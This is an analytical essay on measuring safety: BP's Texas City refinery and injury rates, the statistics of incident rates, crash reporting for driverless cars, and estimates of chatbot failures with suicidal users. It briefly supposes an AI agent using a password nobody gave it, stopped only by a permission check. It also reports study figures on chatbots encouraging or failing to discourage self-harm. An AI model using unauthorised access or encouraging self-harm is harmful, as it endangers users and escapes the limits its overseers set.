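In July 2004 BP's global head of refining and marketing visited Texas City, and the site's managers reported their "best ever" injury rate. Earlier that year, a furnace pipe had burst there and caused a $30 million fire, and a contractor had died in a fall. In September hot water and steam killed two more workers. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

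Other figures worsened. Losses of containment, in which hazardous material escapes from its pipes or tanks, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. More thorough reporting could account for some of that rise, but audits also found equipment in poor condition. Over the same period, the share of process-safety actions that staff completed fell from 95 to 79 percent. The site's process safety manager noted that the share had dropped since 2003, when the company stopped using it to calculate bonuses.

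BP's head of health and safety for refining said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. After the explosion, BP set up an independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had made the same mistake across its five American refineries, taking improving injury rates as evidence that it was controlling the risk of major accidents. This gave BP "a false sense of confidence".

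The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed BP's inaction on years of budget cuts as well as the low injury rate. Managers had already read several reports that warned of a major accident, so a better indicator would have helped only if BP had also been willing to pay for repairs.

### Falls and leaks

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once, including neighbours.

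These hazards need different precautions. Keeping a tower from overfilling takes working gauges, regular inspections and enough trained staff; handrails and seat belts do not help. In 2004 the refinery's staff recorded 48,000 observations of how people worked, under a programme that did not usually cover process equipment. Workers complained that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophic accidents.

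A leak that does not ignite usually injures nobody, so it adds nothing to the injury rate, even if it nearly caused a disaster. Most injuries come from everyday accidents, so the total can fall even when leaks injure more people. A refinery might have 96 injuries a year from falls, cuts and strains, and four from leaks. If better housekeeping halves the everyday injuries while injuries from leaks double, the refinery can still report a drop from 100 injuries to 56.

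Even deaths barely affected the rate, because BP counted a death as one case, the same as a cut that needed a stitch. The refinery had about 1,800 employees, who would work about 3.6 million hours a year, so the three deaths in 2004 would add only 3 × 200,000 ÷ 3,600,000, or 0.17, to the annual rate.

In 2004, three BP engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published the lessons from three accidents at the company's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. They warned that traditional measures, such as time lost to injuries, reveal little about process safety.

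### How much of a rate is chance

Injury rates have another weakness, which matters most at small workplaces. A site with 200,000 hours of work and two recordable cases has a rate of 2.0. If injuries happen independently and at a steady underlying rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events:

**probability of N cases = λᴺ × e^(−λ) ÷ N!**

Here λ is the average number of cases per year the site would have over many such years. If λ is 2, the site will have no injuries in about one year in seven, and four or more about equally often, even if its safety doesn't change.

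The same formula shows that two cases give only a rough estimate of λ. The site would have only a 2.5 percent chance of two or more cases if λ were 0.24, and only a 2.5 percent chance of two or fewer if λ were 7.2, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 7.2. The site could be one of the safest in its industry, or its true injury rate could be more than three times the recorded rate.

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) made this case to the construction industry, where clients often use the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) to choose contractors. It gave three imaginary companies as examples.

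| | Cases | Hours worked | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 35 to 1,129 |
| Company B | 7 | 980,000 | 1.4 | 0.69 to 2.95 |
| Company C | 24 | 6,000,000 | 0.8 | 0.54 to 1.19 |

Chance could easily produce the gap between B and C, but a client might still choose C because its rate is little more than half of B's. The intervals come from a shortcut formula that is less reliable for very small counts. For two cases in 200,000 hours, it gives an interval of 0.55 to 7.29, with a lower limit more than twice the exact one.

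To report a rate of 1.0 case per 200,000 hours accurately to one decimal place, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.05, a company needs about 300 million hours of work, or a year's work for 150,000 people. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so a 5 percent margin requires about 1,500 cases, which take 300 million hours at that rate.

Hallowell and colleagues also analysed 15 years of monthly injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction companies. They fitted a statistical model to each company's past rates and tested how well it predicted later ones. The best model predicted the observed rate in only 2 to 4 percent of trials, so they concluded that 96 to 98 percent of the variation was random. Useful predictions required at least 100 months of data.

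The test does not fully support the conclusion, because the share of predictions that fail is not the same as the share of variation that comes from chance. Two companies can both have unpredictable months and still have different average rates over ten years. The size of the dataset is also doubtful. Working the stated 3.26 trillion hours in 15 years would take about 109 million full-time workers, far more than ten construction companies could employ. If the figure should be 3.26 billion, the companies would have had about 109,000 workers, which is plausible. The intervals in the table are sound either way because they do not depend on these data.

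The injury rate at Texas City was a third of the average, which at a site with 1,800 employees probably reflects a real difference in recorded injuries rather than chance. At a rate of 1.0, the site would have about 18 cases a year, and the interval around that rate would be roughly 0.6 to 1.6. Underreporting may account for some of the difference. The refinery's 2005 safety plan warned that staff were not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". But even a complete count of injuries would not have revealed the danger in the tower.

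### Where the rate still works

Hallowell and colleagues advise companies not to use the injury rate to compare contractors, reward managers or judge safety programmes. They think it is useful, at best, for comparing industries or sectors over long periods.

Chance has little effect on a national injury rate because a whole country has so many cases. With the 2.4 million cases that American private employers reported for 2025, chance alone would move the rate by only about 0.003 in either direction. Sampling adds more error, and unrecorded injuries add much more, but the rate is still worth keeping. Most workplace injuries are ordinary ones such as strained backs and cut hands, and a government needs to know whether these are becoming more common.

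The national figures are much less useful for finding sites that might explode. In 1989, an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. Afterward, OSHA acknowledged that the petrochemical industry had a lower accident rate than the rest of manufacturing, and said it would consider the risk of catastrophe when choosing where to inspect. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that between 1995 and the Texas City explosion, federal inspectors did none of the planned, comprehensive process-safety inspections at refineries that OSHA's policy called for.

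### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that fewer minor accidents mean fewer disasters has a long history. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety trainers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. People who use the triangle to predict disasters usually assume that the proportions are fixed and that minor and major accidents have the same causes. If both assumptions are true, a company that prevents half its minor accidents will also prevent about half its major ones.

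Recorded injuries in the United States fell much faster than deaths at work between 1992 and 2003, probably in large part because recordkeeping changed, so the triangle's proportions depend partly on which minor injuries employers record.

Hallowell and colleagues found no association between injury rates and deaths at the companies they studied, and concluded that injuries and deaths happen for different reasons. This finding is evidence against using the overall injury rate to predict deaths, but it is weaker evidence that no link exists, because deaths are so rare that a modest link would be hard to detect.

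Heinrich's idea is more convincing when applied to one kind of accident at a time. A roofer who slips may bruise a knee or die, depending on where he lands, so slips on roofs are a reasonable warning of fatal falls. The kind of injury matters too. In the coal mines that Morantz studied, traumatic injuries were a better guide to deaths than total reported injuries.

Texas City had plenty of warnings of the right kind. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups, and stayed there for over an hour in nearly half. The stack had also released flammable material in eight serious incidents since 1994, three of which did not appear in any BP database. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's accounts conflict on whether the refinery's owners investigated two of the eight or none. Managers who counted these events would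 have known to look at the tower and the stack. They could not have predicted from the count when an explosion would happen, because all the earlier start-ups with a high level had ended without one.

### Counting leaks and failed safeguards

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, work with the steelworkers' union on a national standard for process-safety indicators. The institute published its standard, Recommended Practice 754, in 2010. An event can count in any of the standard's four tiers without injuring anyone.

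| Tier | What companies count | Example from Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks that have serious consequences or exceed a set quantity | The release that exploded |
| 2 | Leaks with lesser consequences or smaller quantities | A smaller release of vapour from the stack |
| 3 | Challenges to safeguards, such as a relief valve opening or a level passing its safe limit | A start-up with too much liquid in the tower |
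| 4 | Failures to keep up safety routines | Overdue inspections and unfinished safety actions |

Companies use standard definitions for Tiers 1 and 2, so outsiders can compare their published figures. Sites choose their own measures for Tiers 3 and 4, mainly for internal use.

Counting leaks separately from injuries does not remove the problem of chance. A refinery may have only one or two Tier 1 leaks a year, and two leaks give as wide an interval as two injuries. Tier 3 events are more common, but the number recorded depends on how many gauges and alarms a site has and whether anyone reviews the readings. A refinery may therefore appear more dangerous after it installs better sensors, as an AI developer may after it reviews more conversations.

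The standard also uses hours worked as the denominator for Tiers 1 and 2. Hours worked are a better measure of exposure to falls than to leaks. If a refinery automates some of its work, its workers' hours drop, but it may still hold just as much flammable liquid. For a tower that tends to overfill when operators restart it, the number of start-ups would be a better measure of exposure.

BP was already counting leaks before the explosion, so a standard like this might not have prevented it. But a published leak count would have made it harder for executives to treat the injury rate as a measure of all the refinery's risks.

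### Which AI near misses count

An AI developer could make BP's mistake by treating a fall in common errors as evidence that its systems are unlikely to cause a disaster. A chatbot that gives half as much wrong tax advice is better for users, but it may still help someone make a chemical weapon. A single total of AI incidents would hide a change in rare, dangerous events, as the total of 56 injuries hid the leaks in the imaginary refinery. Frequent minor harms and the precursors of severe ones therefore need separate counts.

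A near miss belongs in the data series on severe harm only if it shares a mechanism with the disaster. One test is what else would have had to go wrong. In the tower's earlier start-ups, an explosion would have required only that the level keep rising until liquid reached the open stack, and that the vapour then meet a spark. If an AI agent uses a password that nobody gave it, and only a permission check stops it from copying a hospital's records, one more failure would have caused a serious breach. A chatbot insulting a patient is not a near miss for that kind of breach, because no plausible chain of further failures would lead from the insult to stolen records.

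Sometimes the answer depends on details that outsiders cannot see. Suppose a chatbot explains how to make a stink bomb even though its developer told it not to. The failure is a serious warning if the same filter is supposed to block questions about chemical weapons, but it is much less informative if a separate, stricter filter handles those questions. Proposals to make developers report near misses would therefore work better if they required each report to state which safeguard failed and which one prevented the harm.

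Refinery engineers can study earlier explosions to learn which precursors matter. The worst AI accidents people fear have not happened, so any list of their precursors is partly guesswork. Registers should therefore keep a full description of each near miss as well as its category. If a serious accident happens, investigators can then search the older records for events with the same mechanism, including those nobody thought important.

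## Driverless cars: compulsory crash reports and miles driven

Driverless cars come closer than most AI products to having the two numbers needed for an injury rate, a count of injuries and a measure of exposure. American companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In California they must also report crashes and miles driven to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

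### The federal order

NHTSA introduced its Standing General Order in June 2021. The order binds only the companies it names. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed but require a human to watch the road the whole time.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash only if the system was on during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. The company must report within five calendar days of hearing about the crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, if any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag goes off. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs a tow. Companies must report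 less serious crashes involving these systems by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or crashed on its own.

| Crash | Report due |
|---|---|
| A driverless taxi knocks over a cyclist, who bruises a knee | Within five days |
| A driverless taxi scrapes a bollard, causing $300 of damage | By the 15th of the next month |
| Another driver bumps a driverless taxi at a red light, causing $600 of damage | None |
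| A car using Level 2 assistance hits a fence and needs a tow, but no air bag goes off and nobody goes to hospital | None |
| The same crash, but an air bag goes off | Within five days |

Like a stitch in the American injury log, an air bag deployment is a criterion that an outsider can check. A company's duty to report starts when it hears of an alleged crash from any source, including a newspaper or a lawsuit, so it can't wait until it is sure of the facts. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

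The original order required companies to report certain crashes within one day and update the report on the tenth day, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). The 2025 amendment replaced this with the five-day deadline and added the $1,000 threshold. It also stopped requiring a monthly return from companies with nothing to report, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains. This saves paperwork, but NHTSA can no longer tell from the returns whether a company that files nothing had no crashes or ignored the order. NHTSA publishes the reports from before and after the amendment in separate files, and anyone who joins them needs to allow for the narrower definition of a reportable crash.

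Counts of Level 2 crashes are hard to compare between manufacturers because some get crash data more reliably than others. Some cars transmit data to the manufacturer almost immediately after a crash. Other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes for that reason alone. Even when reporting is compulsory, then, a developer that looks harder for incidents may appear to have more of them. This is less of a problem for driverless taxis, whose operators own the cars and usually have detailed sensor records.

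The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, and in 2026 NHTSA refused requests to add mileage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning system for safety defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency also declined to collect near misses because of the extra work for companies. It expects about 5,425 reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,704 on Level 2 systems, from just over 100 companies, and estimates that each report takes about two hours to prepare.

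The decision not to require mileage is defensible for finding defects, because NHTSA can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. But the public cannot tell from the federal data alone whether driverless cars are becoming safer.

### California adds the miles

California has collected mileage for years, but only for tests. Vehicles with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV (2026). The old rule on crashes, California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions*, also applied only to cars operating under a testing permit. Companies had ten days to report any collision that caused damage, injury or death. The rule did not cover driverless taxis in ordinary commercial service, which run under deployment permits.

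California's new autonomous vehicle regulations took effect on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive in the country. Companies must now send the state the same crash reports that they send to NHTSA, both for vehicles being tested and for those in commercial service. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires them to report test miles monthly and commercial miles quarterly, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. Depending on the permit, companies also report hard braking, system failures and vehicles that get stuck. These reports resemble the refinery industry's counts of events that strain safeguards.

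The regulations for commercial vehicles also fill two gaps in the federal system. They require a company with no collisions to report that it had none. If NHTSA rescinds its order, California will keep the June 2025 version in force, according to the adopted text from California DMV. If NHTSA revises the order instead, California's definition will change with it.

Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer asks for a priority review. When officers issue a notice without stopping the car, they send the DMV their own copy, which gives the state a small set of records that does not depend on the company.

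These improvements make the new data harder to compare with the old. If another driver bumped a test car at a red light and caused $600 of damage, the company would normally have reported it in 2025, but it no longer has to. A drop in California's reported minor collisions in 2026 would therefore not by itself show that the cars had improved.

AI-enabled medical devices have compulsory incident reports but no measure of use equivalent to miles driven. American manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to, or about a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. Nobody has to report how often doctors use the device, and the FDA warns that its reports cannot be used to calculate incident rates. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic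 et al., 2025) examined the reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the system was inadequate for assessing their safety.

### Comparing news stories with official records

California's records allow a rare test of AIID, a database built on news reports. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly number of autonomous-vehicle incidents in AIID with the number of collisions that companies reported to the DMV. AIID had 0 to 4 incidents a month, while companies reported 0 to 22 collisions. The paper gives the period as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months, so its exact results should be read with some caution.

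The two series were only weakly correlated. Their correlation coefficient was 0.123, on a scale from −1 (a perfect negative linear relationship) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect positive one). A straight-line relationship with one series therefore accounts for about 1.5 percent (0.123 squared) of the variation in the other. Because journalists may report a crash weeks after it happens, the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months, and none was statistically significant.

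Abraham and colleagues then tested whether AIID could at least show the general state of the risk. They defined six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They used fixed rules to assign each month to a phase, based on how that month's count compared with the average and whether the recent trend was upward. The phases from AIID matched those from the DMV in 15.3 percent of months.

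Some matches would happen by luck. Given how often each phase occurred in each series, chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7 percent of months. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining possible agreement the two series achieved:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

or (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so AIID told the researchers almost nothing about the official phase.

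Much of the disagreement came from the 46 of 85 months in which AIID had no incidents. The rules classed these months as "no evidenced occurrence", a phase that never appeared in the DMV data, so none of them could match. In the remaining 39 months the phases agreed 13 times, against about eight expected by chance. That is still poor, but it suggests that AIID's main weakness here was having too few cases for a monthly series. AIID averaged about 0.6 incidents a month over the full period from 2014, so a single crash put a month above average, and no month fell into either "rare" phase.

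The two records also differ in scope. California's collisions came from test cars. The 75 incidents the researchers took from AIID include allegations about how Tesla marketed its driver assistance and a wildfire case involving the navigation app Waze. Even a complete AIID would therefore not have matched the DMV's record exactly.

Press attention can even rise while crashes fall. After Cruise suspended its driverless taxis in October 2023, following the pedestrian's injury in San Francisco, its collisions in the DMV's record fell almost to zero. AIID's incidents rose slightly over the next six months, which the researchers attribute to the surge in coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but AIID alone would have given no sign that most of Cruise's cars had been taken out of service.

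### An apparent fall in the rate

Abraham and colleagues also calculated a rate, using the test miles that companies reported between December 2020 and November 2024. AIID had 39 incidents for those 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly rate appeared to fall by an average of 0.023 each month, which would add up to a drop of about 1.1 over four years, large compared with the average of 1.67.

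However, the p-value was 0.274. If the true rate had stayed constant, a trend at least this strong in either direction would appear about 27 percent of the time, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is 5 percent. This result is too weak to establish the paper's claim that growth in driving, not growing danger, explains the number of incidents, though the claim may be true. Even the trend in the raw count is unclear over the full period, since the count shows no significant trend in one appendix model (p = 0.775) and a significant rise in another (p = 0.007).

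A more basic problem is that the rate's numerator and denominator do not match. The incidents include some involving Teslas and some outside California, while the miles come only from cars that companies were testing in the state. More data of the same kind would make the trend more precise, but it still would not measure those cars' safety.

### Can experts fill the gap?

The researchers accept that software cannot estimate the risk from AIID data. They propose that panels of experts study the incidents together with the statistics and declare which phase a harm has reached, as public health officials do in an epidemic. They conclude that someone who knows the field is "capable of making grounded declarations of incident risk".

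The researchers' only test on driverless cars was their own reading of the AI Incident Database (AIID). They left out Teslas, focused on California, and used the remaining reports to identify three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022, and its exit in October 2023. They avoided company safety reports to see how much AIID alone would reveal.

This shows that an informed reader can use AIID to work out roughly when companies entered or left a market, but not that experts can judge risk. The researchers assumed that no company would make its cars more dangerous, and therefore that changes in incidents would mostly reflect changes in miles driven. A panel would need to find out whether the cars were in fact becoming more dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that their reading identified changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk. They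 had also already analysed the DMV's records in the same paper, so they knew the answer before they turned to AIID.

A proper test would not be expensive. Several outside experts could read the AIID entries without seeing the official data and estimate whether crashes per mile rose or fell each quarter. The organisers could then compare the experts' estimates with the DMV's collision and mileage data, and with each other. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tested its injury coders in a similar way. Road safety experts might do better than the software, but nobody has measured the difference yet.

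### What a human driver would have done

Abraham and colleagues compare their rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles with a national figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. They advise caution, but the figures are too different to compare, because AIID contains near misses and omits most minor collisions. Test cars never drove more than 1.05 million miles in any month with mileage data, so a month with 22 official collisions would have had a rate of at least 21 per million. The cars could look slightly safer than human drivers or ten times as dangerous, depending on the list of crashes used.

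A fair comparison uses crash rates from the same kinds of roads. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than busy city streets. The national average includes both, so it is too strict a standard for a taxi fleet that works mostly in city centres.

The crashes being compared must also be equally severe. A driverless taxi's operator must report a scraped bollard, but a human driver who scrapes one will probably tell nobody. Air bag deployments and hospital visits are better thresholds because they mean much the same whoever was driving. AIID is little help in comparing severity. The researchers used a severity label designed for national security, and none of the 75 incidents was rated "severe", even the crashes that killed people.

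Then there are the human crashes that never reach the police. NHTSA has estimated that police records miss about 60 percent of crashes that cause only damage and 32 percent of those that cause injury. Suppose the 2.1 reported crashes consist of 1.5 with damage only and 0.6 with injuries. The corrected rate is

1.5 ÷ 0.40 + 0.6 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 4.6 crashes per million miles

or more than twice the reported figure. The correction makes driverless cars look better, so it needs to be well founded. It matters much less for serious injuries, which the police usually hear about.

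Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles can also mislead. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash, but the denominator includes the miles of both vehicles. A driverless fleet's rate normally includes every crash involving any of its cars. To be comparable, the human rate therefore has to count crashed vehicles, which raises it further.

Waymo's researchers tried to meet these conditions in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study of driving with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. They compared it with human driving in the same cities and adjusted the general injury rate for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer that caused serious injuries or worse. The second figure is based on only a handful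 of Waymo crashes, so its margin of error is wide.

The company employs the researchers and supplies the miles, much as an employer reports both the injuries and the hours worked that make up its own injury rate. Outsiders can check the crashes in NHTSA's files, and California's new mileage reports could let them check some of the miles if the DMV publishes enough detail. Insurance claims provide another check, since they come from people who say that a car harmed them. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024), a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, found nine property damage claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 78 expected for human drivers, and two injury claims, compared with 26 expected. Claims depend on fault as well as on crashes, but these results are consistent with the crash reports.

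Deaths are much harder to compare. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has objected that driverless fleets have not driven far enough to show whether they kill fewer people. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would need to drive. American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would average three deaths over 275 million miles and have only a 5 percent chance of none, so no deaths over that distance would be good evidence that a fleet was safer. Over the 56.7 million miles in Waymo's study, the chance of no deaths at that rate would be better than even. The study therefore could not show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, although the evidence that they cause fewer injuries is strong.

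## Chatbots and suicidal users: estimating a rate without compulsory reports

Companies that run driverless taxis must report their crashes and, in California, their miles. No one has to report how many conversations chatbots have with users who are thinking about suicide, or how often the chatbots respond badly. These conversations are also unusually private. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, so nobody around her could have reported the conversations.

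Mengesha and colleagues estimated a rate using only public data, and from it concluded that the average conversation had become safer while total harm grew.

### A question with a denominator

Their method starts with a question in a fixed form: among whom, exposed to what, how many harmful events, in what period? They adapted it from a template medical researchers use for questions about treatments. They considered conversations in which American users sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many of these, per calendar year, the chatbot encouraged the thoughts or failed to discourage them.

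The form requires an analyst to choose a denominator before counting anything. It also reveals choices that a reader might otherwise miss, such as how to define failure. "Failed to discourage" puts an inadequate response in the same category as active encouragement. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after users disclosed suicidal thoughts, chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent of cases and discouraged it in 56.4 percent. The failure rate is therefore 9.9 percent if only encouragement and facilitation count, but 43.6 percent if every response that did not discourage self-harm counts. Neither figure applies to ordinary users, because the researchers chose logs from people caught up in delusions.

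### Four tiers of evidence

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for both periods, using the best evidence available.

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the number from an authoritative source | Driverless-car crashes reported to the federal regulator |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | Conversations about suicide |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after a face-recognition error |
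| 4 | Abstain | AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms |

The rule is to abstain if the experts cannot agree or if their range spans more than a factor of 100. For the cyberattacks, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in one set of data, while breaches across the financial sector rose by about 40 percent, and nobody knew how many attacks had failed, so Mengesha and colleagues left the trend unclassified. Publishing a table with such blanks is useful because a regulator can see which data to demand.

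If the trends in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure are both clear enough, the analyst assigns a category. "Mitigating" means that exposure is growing while harm per unit falls, and "escalating" means that harm per unit is rising while exposure grows or holds steady. Two other categories cover shrinking exposure. The analyst is only as confident in the category as in the weaker of the two estimates.

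### From weekly users to inadequate responses

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent.

To apply this to American users of all chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues needed to know how many there were. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, about 18 percent of them in the United States, and received roughly 75 percent of web traffic to the main AI services. That gives

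140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 34 million

About 50,000 people a week, or 220,000 a month, make up 0.15 percent of weekly American users. The researchers counted one conversation per person per week. The same steps give 243 million weekly users by December 2025. They estimated the months in between by drawing straight lines between the known figures.

They then used OpenAI's grading of its own models to estimate that 60 percent of responses were inadequate through July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. The table reconstructs the result from these inputs.

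| | Conversations | Inadequate share | Conversations with an inadequate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| All of 2025 | 12.3 million | 33% | 4.1 million |

The paper rounds the 2025 totals to 12 million and 4 million. Exposure therefore tripled and harm grew by a factor of about 1.7, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.57 times its former level (1.7 ÷ 3). The paper mistakenly prints this division as 3/1.7. The unrounded factors give 0.56.

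The yearly totals do not show the sharp fall in late 2025. Estimated from the same inputs, inadequate responses peaked at about 640,000 in July 2025 and fell to about 130,000 by December, roughly the level of January 2024. Total harm rose from one year to the next, but saying so would be misleading as a description of late 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and reversal within a period.

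### What the percentages mean

The researchers gave the "mitigating" category a weight of 58.6 percent, "unclassifiable" 31.6 percent and "escalating" 9.8 percent. To get these weights, they set a range for each of the four estimates, judging that the true harm in each year was probably between half and double their estimate and that exposure was probably within a factor of 1.5. A computer then drew many random sets of values from those ranges and classified each set.

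The 58.6 percent figure includes a deliberate penalty for mixed evidence, so it is not the chance that chatbots became safer per conversation. Before the penalty, about 82 percent of the draws were classed as mitigating, 14 percent as escalating and 4 percent as too close to call. The penalty sets the total weight of all the named categories to roughly the gap between the first two shares, about 68 points, and moves the rest to "unclassifiable".

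The weights also depend heavily on the ranges, which the analysts set by judgement. If harm were uncertain by a factor of three instead of two, "mitigating" would drop to about 39 percent and "unclassifiable" would rise to about 49 percent. The computer drew harm and exposure independently, although the researchers had calculated one from the other. If their user numbers are 30 percent too high, so are both estimates, and the rate does not change.

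Their driverless-car example shows how compulsory reports reduce uncertainty. Companies reported 537 relevant crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The crash counts were uncertain by a factor of only 1.1, and the researchers assigned 91 percent to "mitigating". This result is a little generous because the regulator stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes in June 2025, and the researchers did not adjust for that.

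### How one report swamps a count

The researchers also searched AIID and OECD AIM to find the lowest number of harms consistent with the record.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, estimated harms | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | at least 5,000-fold |
| OECD AIM, people harmed, after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 4 | fourfold |
| Estimate from usage data | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

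Both AIID harms in 2024 were individual suicides. Two broad entries dominate the 2025 figure. One covers chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm, and the other covers OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Those users were exposed to a possible failure, but the statement does not show that the chatbot failed them. The software that read the database therefore appears to have counted exposure as harm. If an editor had filed both entries as "issues" instead of incidents, the figure would have risen from 2 to a few dozen at most.

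Mengesha and colleagues say that the databases at least point in the same direction as their main estimate. This is weak support, because one of the two large entries repeats the company's own announcement. Their written procedure also calls for abstaining when either year has fewer than three matches, and AIID had only two for 2024. They checked the software against human readers, and on chatbot entries it agreed with the readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other. But they checked only whether an entry matched the question, and the problem here was the number of harms assigned to it.

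### One company's grades

Because the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of inadequate responses, the fall in the rate reflects only the fall in that share, from 60 to 33 percent. The user numbers look too high, but they affect the rate only by determining how much weight each month gets. The estimate of 243 million weekly users nearly equals the 249 million American adults who use the internet, so it probably counts people once for each chatbot they use.

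The grades are harder to defend because they come from test conversations that OpenAI selected as likely to produce bad responses. OpenAI warned that the error rates were "not representative of average production traffic", so the true number of inadequate responses may be far below 4 million. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* also applied the test results to real use, presenting the October model's 9 percent failure rate as the rate at which ChatGPT fails to direct people to help.

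The trend can still be right if the tests exaggerate every model's failures equally. The figure for the older model, GPT-4o, has the weakest support. OpenAI stated that the August and October versions of GPT-5 complied with its standards 77 and 91 percent of the time, close to the researchers' 80 and 92. For GPT-4o it gave mainly relative comparisons, and it published nothing on the models that ChatGPT used in early 2024. Clinicians who rated responses to difficult conversations found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o. The researchers used failure rates of 60 percent for GPT-4o and 8 percent for the October model, a drop of 87 percent.

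The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots, which had close to 40 percent of the traffic by the end of 2025, improved in the same months and by the same amount as ChatGPT. The table shows how much these two assumptions matter. The second row leaves other chatbots at 60 percent throughout. The third uses the clinicians' figure and assumes that the August model fell somewhere between GPT-4o and the October model.

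| Assumption | Rate in 2025 as a share of 2024 | Inadequate responses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.56 | 4 million |
| Only ChatGPT improved | about 0.72 | 5.3 million |
| ChatGPT and the others improved as much as clinicians found | 0.71 to 0.81 | 5.2 to 6.0 million |

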